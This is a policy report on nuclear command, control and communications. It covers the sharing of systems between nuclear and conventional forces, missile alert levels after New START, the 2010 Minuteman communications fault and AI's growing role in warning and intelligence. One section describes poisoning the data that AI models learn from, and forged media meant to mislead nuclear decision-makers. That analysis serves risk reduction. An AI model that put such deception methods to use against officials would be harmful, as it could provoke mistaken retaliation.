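The Pentagon's most ambitious plan to link its forces is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). It aims to pass data from any sensor to any commander or weapon that could use it, across all the American services and those of allies. An Army battery could, for example, fire at a ship that a Navy aircraft had found. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes three stages in the underlying strategy, "sense", "make sense" and "act", with AI central to the second. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into the programme. CJADC2 is still more a plan than a finished network. In April 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon draw up a framework to guide its investments and measure its progress.

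Satellites already mix nuclear and non-nuclear functions extensively. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites can carry the president's orders to nuclear forces through jamming, but they have mainly been used for conventional communication, according to Hays (2026) in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists. GPS satellites carry most of the American sensors that detect nuclear explosions around the world, and they also guide conventional bombs and delivery vans.

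The US government increasingly uses Starshield, the defence version of SpaceX's commercial Starlink network, and the Pentagon is launching large numbers of smaller satellites to track missiles. The AEHF satellites and the older infrared warning satellites have nuclear certification, granted after rigorous checks that they will work exactly as intended even under attack. Hays points out that this process assumes a closed system that engineers can examine from end to end, and that the military is deploying distributed networks faster than anyone can work out how to certify them. A report from the older infrared satellites might be enough on its own to wake the president, but it is unclear how much weight officers should give to poorer data from uncertified satellites. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, says that Lattice, a program from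 the American company Anduril, will autonomously exchange and process data from military satellites, including early-warning data.

Warning sensors often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska warn of nuclear attack and also support missile defence, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017). American infrared satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. This dual role is hard to avoid because a rocket engine gives off the same heat whatever warhead it carries.

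Logistics and training systems get less attention. In 1979, a training scenario reached NORAD's live displays and caused a false alarm. Airborne command posts depend on tanker aircraft and air bases, which in turn rely on computerised supply chains for parts and medical care. A fault in a supply database could keep an aircraft on the ground when commanders needed it. Stefanovich expects AI to take a leading role in military logistics in the near future, so it may be used in these systems well before it plays a large part in warning systems.

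### Acton's argument about entanglement

Analysts call the sharing of sensors, links, bases or carriers by nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. Concern that a conventional war could damage nuclear forces unintentionally goes back decades. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation*, from 1991, among the main works. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, is concerned with command systems in particular. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argues roughly as follows:

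1. Nuclear and conventional operations depend on some of the same satellites, radars and communication links.
2. Non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach these assets, even in orbit or far from the fighting.
3. In a conventional war, an opponent would have good military reasons to attack them.
4. The state under attack might react as if its nuclear forces were the target, and move towards using them.

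Acton describes three ways the victim's reaction could lead to nuclear use. The familiar one is crisis instability, in which a state fears it is about to lose its ability to retaliate and strikes while it still can. The second is "misinterpreted warning". If China destroyed an American warning satellite to weaken the missile defences of US ships in the Pacific, officials in Washington would know that they had lost part of their view of Chinese missile launches, but not why, and could conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. The third is the "damage-limitation window", in which the victim does not expect an immediate nuclear attack but worries that if one came later, it could no longer find the enemy's launchers or intercept the warheads. It then has a reason to act before it loses more.

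The sharing of equipment is well documented, and there is good evidence that this equipment is vulnerable and an attractive target. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called the large American warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". According to the Carnegie Endowment volume, Russian strategists believe that NATO's precision weapons depend on satellites, and that Russia would be bound to exploit this weakness even in a non-nuclear war. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on its command or warning systems. This statement was partly a threat meant to deter such attacks, so it is a poor guide to what a president would do.

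The main objection comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. In *Unraveling Entanglement*, Snyder and Blanc (2023) argue that concern about inadvertent escalation from shared command systems is overstated and that governments can manage the risk. Their view gets some support from an attack in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to read the attack as a prelude to a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia would have had much more reason for alarm if American missiles had done the same damage.

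Wargames suggest that an overconfident attacker may be a bigger problem than a frightened victim. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a wargaming study of cyber operations against nuclear command systems, found that an apparent way into the other side's systems encouraged players to campaign more aggressively against its nuclear forces. Vulnerability had a secondary effect, encouraging players to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate. Players do not face the real consequences of their decisions, but the finding fits poorly with an account that relies mainly on the victim's fear. Acton has a strong case that attacks on shared systems would be dangerous, but less evidence on how often they would end in nuclear use.

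SIPRI thinks AI in conventional forces could amplify these risks by making an attack on shared systems look more likely to succeed. In its example, a state uses AI to help carry out a cyberattack on a satellite that supports both nuclear and conventional forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. If AI helps more states find flaws in such systems, more of them will also be able to break in only to spy. Acton warns that a government could mistake this spying for preparation to destroy the system, since both begin with the same intrusion.

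### The loss of contact with 50 missiles in 2010

Connections can spread an accidental fault as well as an attack. On 23 October 2010, officers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force.

The squadron had five launch control centres. Each normally looked after ten missiles, but cables joined every centre to all 50 so that one could take over from another. The centres shared the line, each sending queries to the missiles in its own time slot. That night one centre sent its queries out of turn, according to an Air Force spokesman quoted in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Its signals collided with the others, and none of the five centres could monitor the missiles properly. After about 45 minutes the crews had isolated the problem and switched control of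 all 50 missiles to a single centre.

The evidence supports the Air Force's explanation, a badly seated circuit card, fairly well. Burns (2013), in *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force*, quotes the investigators' report, which found the card an eighth of an inch short of its proper position. The documents that VICE News reviewed put the gap at a sixteenth of an inch and state that a maintenance worker had installed the card about ten hours earlier. Either gap could have caused the fault. According to the general in charge, contact returned once crews shut down the one faulty centre, as one would expect if the fault lay there. The same thing had happened in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations made then. A simple one was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards to see whether any stuck out.

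Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Air Force, which had an obvious interest in reassuring the public. But Blair, a severe critic of the missile force, accepted that the card was to blame.

The official reassurances are less convincing than the technical explanation. The spokesman said that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected", while Blair wrote that the crews could not have fired them on the president's orders. Both statements can be partly true, because an aircraft with launch equipment could have sent the command by radio. But for three-quarters of an hour, the underground crews could not control the missiles themselves, or notice or stop an unauthorised launch. Security forces took several hours to inspect all the silos. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, called the incident "a big deal". In about 300 shifts,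 he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile perhaps three or four times.

It is less clear whether an attacker could have done something similar. President Barack Obama ordered a review, which produced an 88-page report called "Red Domino" that the government kept secret. Blair, citing officials involved, wrote that the investigators found internet connections at the silos through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, leaving them out of action for days or weeks. But Robert Morris, a retired colonel and one of the report's authors, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". Blair's claim also contradicts the description of the system as air-gapped. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the report. The accident does show that isolating a network from the internet does not protect it against faults that spread inside it.

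### How AI creates new links

AI increases the demand for data. Pathfinder, the NORAD tool, is useful because it combines data from more than 300 sensors, and each sensor needs a link. Hays describes a future version of CJADC2 in which AI would divide missile tracking among radars and satellites, regardless of which service or country owned them. Machine-learning models also need new training data as equipment and opponents change. A technician who now carries an update across an air gap a few times a year might have to do so every week to keep a model current.

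Some AI will affect nuclear decisions without being part of a nuclear system. This is the main concern of Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, once led Project Maven, which used computer vision to find objects in drone footage. He writes that the Air Force alone owns over 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and that far more non-nuclear systems feed into the nuclear ones or could do so. An error in one AI model can pass through several of these systems before it reaches a leader, who may not know that AI was involved.

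A computer-vision model could mistake a convoy of fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers leaving their base. A language model might then include the sighting in the day's intelligence summary, and an analyst who finds the summary plausible might pass it on as evidence that the other country is preparing for war. None of this software is part of NC3, but if a warning satellite then reports a launch, the officers will judge the report against what they already believe.

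Suppose, using invented figures, that officers think there is a one in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way, and that the satellite is 100 times more likely to give such a report during an attack than at other times. After the report, they should put the chance at about 1 per cent. If the mistaken intelligence had already raised their starting estimate to one in 100, the same report should bring it to about 50 per cent, even though the satellite has worked exactly as before. A radar check would still help, but it would have to correct a much stronger expectation of war.

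Shanahan also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. That is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's testimony six months earlier about adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture", which Shanahan's article quotes in part. His argument does not depend on this claim, because he considers indirect integration almost certain. He also thought language models were too brittle for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have become much more capable since then, but if another program misidentified a convoy, a better model would still be working from that error.

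### Attacks that need no break-in

An opponent could cause such errors on purpose. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in November, draws on interviews with 32 experts in nuclear security and technology. One interviewee said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." For instance, an air gap around the launch system does not prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material where a model will learn from it or look it up. If the model uses public websites or commercial satellite images, the attacker can do this without breaking into a government computer. An air gap also does not stop forged audio or video of a trusted person, which can reach a leader through a private phone or an ordinary news broadcast.

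Interviewees said such a campaign could use false information to provoke a mistaken retaliation, make a president disbelieve a real warning, or make the president doubt whether the forces were ready or loyal. Even if every officer followed the correct procedure, the result could be "good decisions based on bad information", a phrase used in the study.

The people who run nuclear forces are also easier to find than before. Shaw and colleagues describe a meteorologist posted to an Air Force station in Montana in 1969 who placed about one catalogue order a year. They compare him with his successors, whose smartphones can exchange up to 200 fields of data with a single cell tower. Companies sell some of this data. An opponent could use AI to pick out launch officers and maintenance workers from it and send each of them messages designed to deceive or distract. One interviewee imagined a "digital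 decimation", planned over years, that would reduce a state's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more when the attacker set it off.

Neither Shanahan nor the NTI study gives a case in which an AI error or a forgery reached a nuclear decision. The study does not present a consensus of its interviewees, so its more dramatic ideas may each be one person's opinion. A forged video probably would not start a war on its own, because governments have other ways to check whether an opposing leader really made a threat. It could do more harm in the days before a false alarm, by making an attack seem likely.

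### When more links make a system safer

Military planners want several ways to send an order because an enemy may cut some of them. A network of hundreds of small satellites is much harder to destroy than a handful of large ones. The NTI study's interviewees also expected that more sensors, and AI that could combine their data quickly, would reduce false warnings. The cables in Wyoming that let one centre disrupt the other four were also useful, because they let a single working centre take control of all 50 missiles.

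Whether an extra link improves safety depends on what the people receiving the messages do with it. Suppose that any one link has a 10 per cent chance of failing to deliver a genuine order, and a 1 per cent chance of delivering a convincing false one. If the links are fully independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Genuine order fails to get through | Crew accepts a false order |
|---|---|---|
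| One link | 10% | 1% |
| Three links, crew acts on any one | 0.1% | about 3% |
| Three links, crew acts only if two agree | 2.8% | about 0.03% |

If the crew acts on an order from any one of the three links, a genuine order is very likely to get through, but the chance of accepting a false one triples. Requiring two links to agree is better than relying on a single link in both respects, which is why the Navy demands a second source. These figures are invented and assume that the links fail independently. If all three links run through one relay station, as in 1961, or if one program merges their messages before the crew sees them, in the worst case the crew effectively has only one link. NTI's interviewees suggested a similar vote among several distinct AI models for early warning. The vote would protect less than it seemed to if the models had learned from the same data, which is quite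 possible because they would all depend on simulated attacks.

More connections can provide both resilience and better information, but only while somebody keeps them independent of each other. Cost discourages this, because the cheapest way to add a link is often to use a satellite network or a program that other links already use.

### Separating nuclear from conventional links

Governments could give nuclear command its own satellites and networks. Faults in conventional systems would then be less likely to spread to the nuclear ones, and an enemy could attack conventional communications without also damaging nuclear communications. The United States plans to do this partly, by replacing the AEHF satellites by the 2030s with a system called Evolved Strategic Satcom and using other satellites for protected tactical communications.

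Separation has drawbacks besides the cost. If a small fleet is dedicated to the nuclear forces, an enemy knows exactly what to destroy to cut them off. Dedicated equipment also carries less everyday traffic, so its faults may go unnoticed for longer. Warning satellites that could not detect conventional missiles would make little sense, even if engineers could design them.

Snyder and Blanc prefer to manage shared systems. They recommend designing command systems for every level of conflict, from daily operations to general nuclear war. They also recommend assessing how these systems would degrade under attack and telling leaders in advance what to expect. A president who expects to lose some satellites in a conventional war is less likely to interpret their loss as the start of a nuclear strike. This approach is cheaper than building a second set of satellites, and a government can begin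 at once. However, it doesn't change how an opponent interprets damage to its own systems.

Neither approach keeps out false information that arrives through conventional intelligence. To address this, Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) in assessments that support nuclear planning, and to map the routes by which AI in conventional systems could influence leaders. The NTI study suggests using cryptographic records to show exactly what data went into a model. Such records can show that nobody changed the data after it was recorded, but not that it was true to begin with.

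### Pledges not to interfere

Blair wanted nuclear-armed rivals to agree that nuclear networks were off limits to cyber intrusion. Such an agreement could build on older ones. A 1971 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. Their arms control treaties also banned interference with the satellites each side used to check compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, included this ban but expired in February 2026.

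A cyber pledge would be harder to enforce. A state can often tell when someone has damaged its satellite, but an intruder in a network may go unnoticed for years. Intelligence agencies want to know how an opponent's nuclear command works, and some governments want the option of disabling it. The United States has reportedly tried to sabotage North Korea's missile programme by digital means. Signatories would also have to agree on what the pledge covered. If it covered every satellite that carried some nuclear traffic, it would also protect a great deal of conventional military communication, and an enemy at war would be unlikely to respect it. Excluding those satellites would leave much of NC3 unprotected. A non-interference pledge therefore works best alongside the separation of nuclear and conventional systems, because a state can more easily promise to spare systems that have no conventional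 use.

Stefanovich thinks the great powers might agree not to attack certain space systems, except perhaps in a direct conflict with each other, because they depend on these systems more than anyone else does. But Acton's argument starts from such a conflict, so an agreement with that exception would lapse when it was most useful.

Acton recommends starting with steps that each government can take alone, such as making its own military more aware of the danger. A government could also require its leader's approval before any of its agencies entered another state's nuclear networks. The government could do this without trusting its opponent or verifying anything, and the rule would reduce the chance that an intelligence agency started a nuclear crisis without its leaders' knowledge.

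## Warheads mounted and ready to launch

A false report of an attack can start a nuclear war only if someone acts on it before discovering the mistake. Readiness is how soon a crew could launch a weapon after receiving an order. It depends mostly on whether the warhead is already mounted on the missile or aircraft that would deliver it.

### From the depot to a few minutes' notice

The least ready warheads sit in a guarded depot away from their missiles, and crews would need hours or days to fetch and fit them. Weapons at a bomber base are closer to use, but they normally stay in bunkers until crews receive orders to load them. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days. Some missiles already carry warheads but are not in a position to fire, such as those on a submarine in port. Crews can launch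 the most ready missiles within minutes.

The usual terms do not match this scale exactly. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count in the SIPRI Yearbook, classes a warhead as deployed if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces. A bomb in a bunker beside a runway therefore counts as deployed. "On high alert" is narrower, covering only warheads on ballistic missiles that crews could fire at very short notice. Launch on warning is a plan to fire such missiles before any enemy warhead lands. A state needs missiles on high alert for this, but it can also keep them on high alert while intending to fire only after the first explosion.

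Kristensen and Korda estimate that 4,012 of the world's 9,745 usable warheads were deployed in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

| State | Usable warheads | Deployed | Where the deployed warheads are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines, 200 at bomber bases |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 on land-based missiles, 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases, 100–120 bombs in Europe |
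| China | 620 | 34 (uncertain) | Possibly a few mobile missiles and a submarine |
| France | 290 | 280 | Submarines and air bases |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | Submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 (uncertain) | Possibly one submarine |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | |

The United States and Russia together have about 2,970 warheads on ballistic missiles, so at least a quarter of these are not on high alert. Most of that quarter are presumably on submarines away from their patrol areas. Britain is a borderline case because its government has said since 1998 that the submarine on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire, but SIPRI counts some British warheads as on high alert. The missiles carry their warheads whatever the notice period, and the crew could shorten it without touching either.

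As far as outsiders can tell, Russia keeps its roughly 1,800 shorter-range warheads in central depots. In December 2024 President Putin called for keeping these forces "on constant alert", but he may have meant only the launchers. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally mounts the warheads.

### China and India

China kept its warheads and missiles apart for decades and still stores nearly all of its warheads this way. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes six alert stages. The first is day-to-day readiness. The next three are levels of preparation, and at the last of these, designated base commanders may launch once they receive a formal order. The fifth stage is a preparatory order that sets the exact timing, and the sixth is the formal order. In a crisis, China would therefore carry out much of the preparation that the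 United States and Russia have already done in peacetime.

The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning, under the name "early warning counterstrike". China has built some 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, which crews do not have to fuel before launch, and has put warning satellites into orbit. In December 2024 it fired several long-range missiles in quick succession, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Its troops also practise for the minutes before an attack. In a November 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot.

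It is much less clear whether any of the new silos hold nuclear warheads. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into them. SIPRI's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds, which is more than the Yearbook supports. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though China could have done it unseen. They can match the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos, but those warheads could still be in storage. President Xi also may not want to give the missile force's new leaders live warheads in peacetime, because he dismissed their predecessors in a corruption scandal that reportedly extended to faulty silo lids.

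The public evidence shows that China is acquiring the means to launch on warning, but not that it has adopted the policy. The same silos and satellites would also help it disperse its forces and retaliate quickly after an attack, and the battalion in the 2021 exercise may have had only conventional missiles.

India's change is smaller and has a simpler cause. A submarine hides so that it can retaliate after an attack on land, and India's World points out that it could not guarantee this if it had to surface in a crisis to assemble its weapons. SIPRI therefore thinks India may have put about 12 warheads on one submarine for occasional patrols. India also seals its newer land-based missiles in canisters, which makes it awkward to store the warheads separately. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power institute, objects that media reports confuse high alert with a submarine's normal operation. This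 criticism of the reporting is fair, but a submarine on patrol still needs warheads aboard to deter an attack.

More of India's warheads may soon go to sea. Indian media reported that the navy commissioned a third ballistic missile submarine on 3 April 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) describes three as the minimum for keeping one on patrol at all times. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports an estimate that more than 160 of India's 190 warheads are for launchers already in service and that others are for new missiles.

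### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under counting rules that differ from SIPRI's. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired. When it expired in February 2026, an American official turned the offer down and called New START a "bad deal". In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. By the end of that period, the two governments had not agreed on a replacement for the treaty. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

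Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

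The end of the treaty lets both countries put more warheads on their existing missiles, though it does not make any missile quicker to launch. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could in theory increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent. Loading its submarines fully would take months, and changing the warheads on every land-based missile could take several years. Russia has said it will stay within the old limits for now.

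Putting more warheads on each missile would strengthen the temptation to launch early. Each American silo missile now carries one warhead, so an attacker who used two to be sure of destroying it would use up more warheads than the United States lost. If the missile carried three, the same two warheads would destroy three. Kristensen and Korda note that one incoming missile with multiple warheads could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, and that leaders who expected this might come under pressure to fire first.

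### How long a president would have

The table below gives approximate times for an attack on American missile silos. The real procedures are secret, so the figures between launch and impact are rough estimates that fit public descriptions.

| Minutes after the enemy launch | Missile from a silo in Russia | Missile from a submarine in the Atlantic or Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the engine | 1 | 1 |
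| Officers finish a first assessment | 4 | 4 |
| President has joined the call and heard the options | 10 | 10 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 22 | 7 |
| Warhead lands | 30 | 15 |
| **Time left to decide** | **12 minutes** | **none** |

The table assumes that the United States needs eight minutes to send the order, fire the missiles and get them clear of their silos. If the president waited for radar to confirm a launch from Russia, perhaps until the twelfth minute, ten minutes would remain to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had only six. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, so the president would have to resolve any doubts before giving the order.

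Launching on warning would fail against the submarine-launched missile unless officers skipped or shortened some of the steps. Failing to launch in time would not disarm the United States. An American missile submarine carries 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, so a single surviving submarine could retaliate with 80 to 100 warheads. Launching on warning mainly saves the 400 warheads in silos, which are less than a quarter of those deployed. A better reason for launching quickly is that the first missiles might kill the president and cut communications with the submarines.

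Other states have different amounts of time. In Russia, either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff must countersign Putin's order. This safeguard is useful, but finding the second person takes time. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. If so, China's times are not much slower than the American ones in the table, at least for a single missile on a test range.

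### Two alarms that waiting resolved

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when the satellite system signalled a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and within minutes he reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that the radars had detected nothing. By his own account, he was not certain he had been right until 23 minutes had passed and no warheads had landed.

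Petrov caught the error with most of the missiles' supposed flight time still left. He had no authority to order a launch, and Soviet commanders would probably have wanted radar confirmation before acting, though popular accounts often credit him with personally preventing a launch. He did spare the commanders a decision under pressure at a very tense time.

A closer call came on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected it, and the operators thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been the start of an attack, meant to blind Russia's radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin,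 who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

Officers kept tracking the rocket until they could see that it was heading out to sea. Bruce Blair and two colleagues wrote that this took about eight minutes and ended only a few minutes before the deadline for a response. Other specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching, since a single rocket was weak evidence of an attack and relations with Washington were fairly good. Even if those specialists are right, the officers needed several minutes of tracking before they could dismiss the threat. A policy of launching sooner, before a submarine's missiles could land, would have taken away that time.

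### Fear of being found

AI can raise the readiness of nuclear weapons without being part of any nuclear command system. A state that fears an opponent could use AI to find its missiles may decide to mount its warheads, send its launchers out of their bases or plan to launch on warning. These measures protect its force from a counterforce attack, which targets nuclear weapons or the systems that command them, but they also leave less time to catch a false alarm.

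Mobile missiles survive mainly because they move. AI can help an attacker find them by searching thousands of satellite images for launchers in the time an analyst would need for a few. AI cannot make a satellite pass overhead more often, show what is inside a tunnel or speed up the attacking missile.

The number of warheads an attacker needs rises steeply with the delay between the last sighting of a launcher and the strike. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour and that a nuclear warhead would destroy it from up to three kilometres away. After 30 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, and the attacker would need about 44 warheads to cover that circle. After ten minutes, the attacker would need about five. Faster image analysis is therefore valuable, but a missile fired from another continent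 still takes about half an hour to arrive. A drone already overhead could strike much sooner, if it survived the air defences.

Attempts to hunt mobile missiles have had mixed results. In 1991 American and allied aircraft flew roughly 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but none was confirmed to have destroyed a launcher. In June 2025 Israel said that it had put about half of Iran's launchers out of action in twelve days. That is a great improvement, even allowing for some exaggeration. But Israeli aircraft could fly freely over much of Iran, and Iran was still firing missiles on the last day. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to do far better and finish within minutes.

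Submarines are harder to find because light and radar waves penetrate only a short way into seawater. Navies therefore rely mostly on sound, and a modern missile submarine moving slowly may be quieter than the sea around it. Machine learning can pick out a faint signal that a human listener would miss, but only if a sensor is close enough to record it. Even at nine kilometres an hour, a submarine could be more than 200 kilometres from its last known position after a day. Submarines cannot always stay hidden, however, and the US Navy followed some noisy Soviet ones for long periods during the Cold War. Cheap underwater drones could make such tracking easier, especially in narrow waters near a base.

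To prevent retaliation, an attacker must destroy every launcher. If it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 12 per cent chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99 per cent increases this to 82 per cent. Kristensen and colleagues write that even a large nuclear power could not stop some retaliation from Chinese launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. They conclude that China does not need missiles on alert in peacetime.

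But a government under threat will not necessarily find these odds reassuring. At 90 per cent, it can expect to have two of its 20 launchers left, and missile defences might stop their missiles. It also has to guess how good the opponent's tracking is. Out of fear, it could therefore raise readiness years before the technology justifies it. AI can also help a state hide its launchers, for example by planning routes around satellite passes or placing decoys where an image-recognition program would detect them. A state that trusts these methods has less reason to mount its warheads, but they will not reassure an opponent that relies on tracking to limit the damage of a war.

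### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Conventional weapons have hit nuclear forces several times in recent years. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases, one of them in eastern Siberia. Ukraine's security service said the drones could use AI to continue their missions if they lost the radio signal. According to Kristensen and Korda, Russia had about 67 strategic bombers before 2025 and about 60 after that year's drone attacks. Russia has also dispersed many of its bombers to other bases.

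Russia's published doctrine of November 2024 allows nuclear use in response to attacks on important military sites if their loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the attack on the bombers, which arguably met this condition, or after the earlier drone attack on its warning radar at Armavir. In both cases most of its retaliatory forces were safe. The bombers account for about 200 of its 1,796 deployed warheads, they do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

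The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a better test, because both have nuclear weapons. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments took steps to keep the conflict conventional. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from their carriers, so no officer had to choose between launching a nuclear-armed missile and losing it, which may have made restraint easier. These cases are good evidence that a conventional strike on nuclear forces does not automatically lead to nuclear war, but weaker evidence about a larger AI-guided campaign that threatened most of a country's retaliatory force, which nobody has yet attempted.

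### Automated retaliation

The most extreme case is a system that prepares or orders retaliation without waiting for the country's leaders. Perimeter, the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, was only partly automatic, since it left the last step to a human crew. A system of this kind could make a false alarm less dangerous in one respect, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if everybody in the capital dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But if the system malfunctioned, fewer people would be in a position to stop it.

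Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could also use automation for coercion. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any country that helped Estonia. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would risk Russia's own destruction. If a machine were set in advance to carry it out, a Russian leader would have no chance to reconsider. When Schwartz and Horowitz put this scenario to British members of parliament and the general public, respondents found the automated threat more credible and were more willing to back down.

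The result gives governments a reason to want such a machine, but the threat would be harder to make in practice. Survey participants can accept that the threat is automatic, but NATO governments would want proof that the machine was switched on and that Moscow could not switch it off. A convincing demonstration might reveal how to disable it. The machine's task would also be harder than Perimeter's, because it would have to distinguish a NATO intervention from an exercise or a shipment of weapons. Modern AI could attempt this, but there would be no previous cases to show how often it was wrong.

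### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means lengthening the time between an order and a launch. A state can do this by storing warheads apart from missiles, removing a part that the missiles need or blocking the silo lids. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older silo missiles off alert, and the Soviet Union did the same with about 500 of its missiles.

The main argument for de-alerting is that it gives people time to discover a mistake. If crews need a day to mount the warheads, a false alarm that lasts eight minutes, or even eight hours, cannot end in a launch. A hacker or a rogue officer would face the same delay. The delay also protects against unforeseen errors, including those of new AI software, because it does not depend on knowing what will go wrong.

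Opponents of de-alerting reply that missiles off alert are easier to destroy and so deter less. Russia and the United States have insisted for decades that they need high alert to discourage a surprise attack on their silos. De-alerting could also lead to a race to re-arm. Suppose that two rivals each need 24 hours to mount their warheads, and one starts six hours before the other. For six hours, only the first could launch. Both would know this, so each would have a reason to start early in a crisis. The other might then see the work as preparation for an attack. China's alert stages already carry this risk, and AI that searches satellite images would help rival states notice the first trucks leaving the depots.

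The value of a six-hour lead in re-arming depends on which forces stay ready. If both rivals have submarines at sea that the other cannot find, the one that re-arms first still cannot attack safely, so it gains little by hurrying. De-alerting silo missiles is therefore a reasonable risk for the United States and Russia while their submarines remain hidden. Better tracking at sea would weaken the case for de-alerting. A country with few or no submarines on patrol has to rely on tunnels and dispersal to protect its weapons, and a race to re-arm is a more serious danger there.

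A more modest step would be to keep the warheads on the missiles but give up the plan to launch on warning. The president would wait for the first explosions before ordering retaliation. No weapons would need re-arming in a crisis, and one government could make the change alone. The wait would last at most half an hour, but that would have been enough in the false alarms of 1983 and 1995. However, an opponent could not verify the change, because the missiles would look the same whether or not their owner intended to wait. De-alerting that involves visible work, such as piling earth on silo lids, is easier to check by satellite, and AI could help inspectors watch hundreds of silos for signs that the earth was being removed.

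## AI in early warning and advice to decision-makers

Waiting before ordering a launch helps a president only if better evidence arrives in the meantime. Most of that evidence already passes through software before anyone sees it, and AI could take over more of the work of turning sensor readings into a warning and a list of possible responses.

### What the software would do

*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) traces the data from the sensors to the leader. The first stage is detection, where a machine-learning model could work faster than today's rule-based programs and look for subtler patterns.

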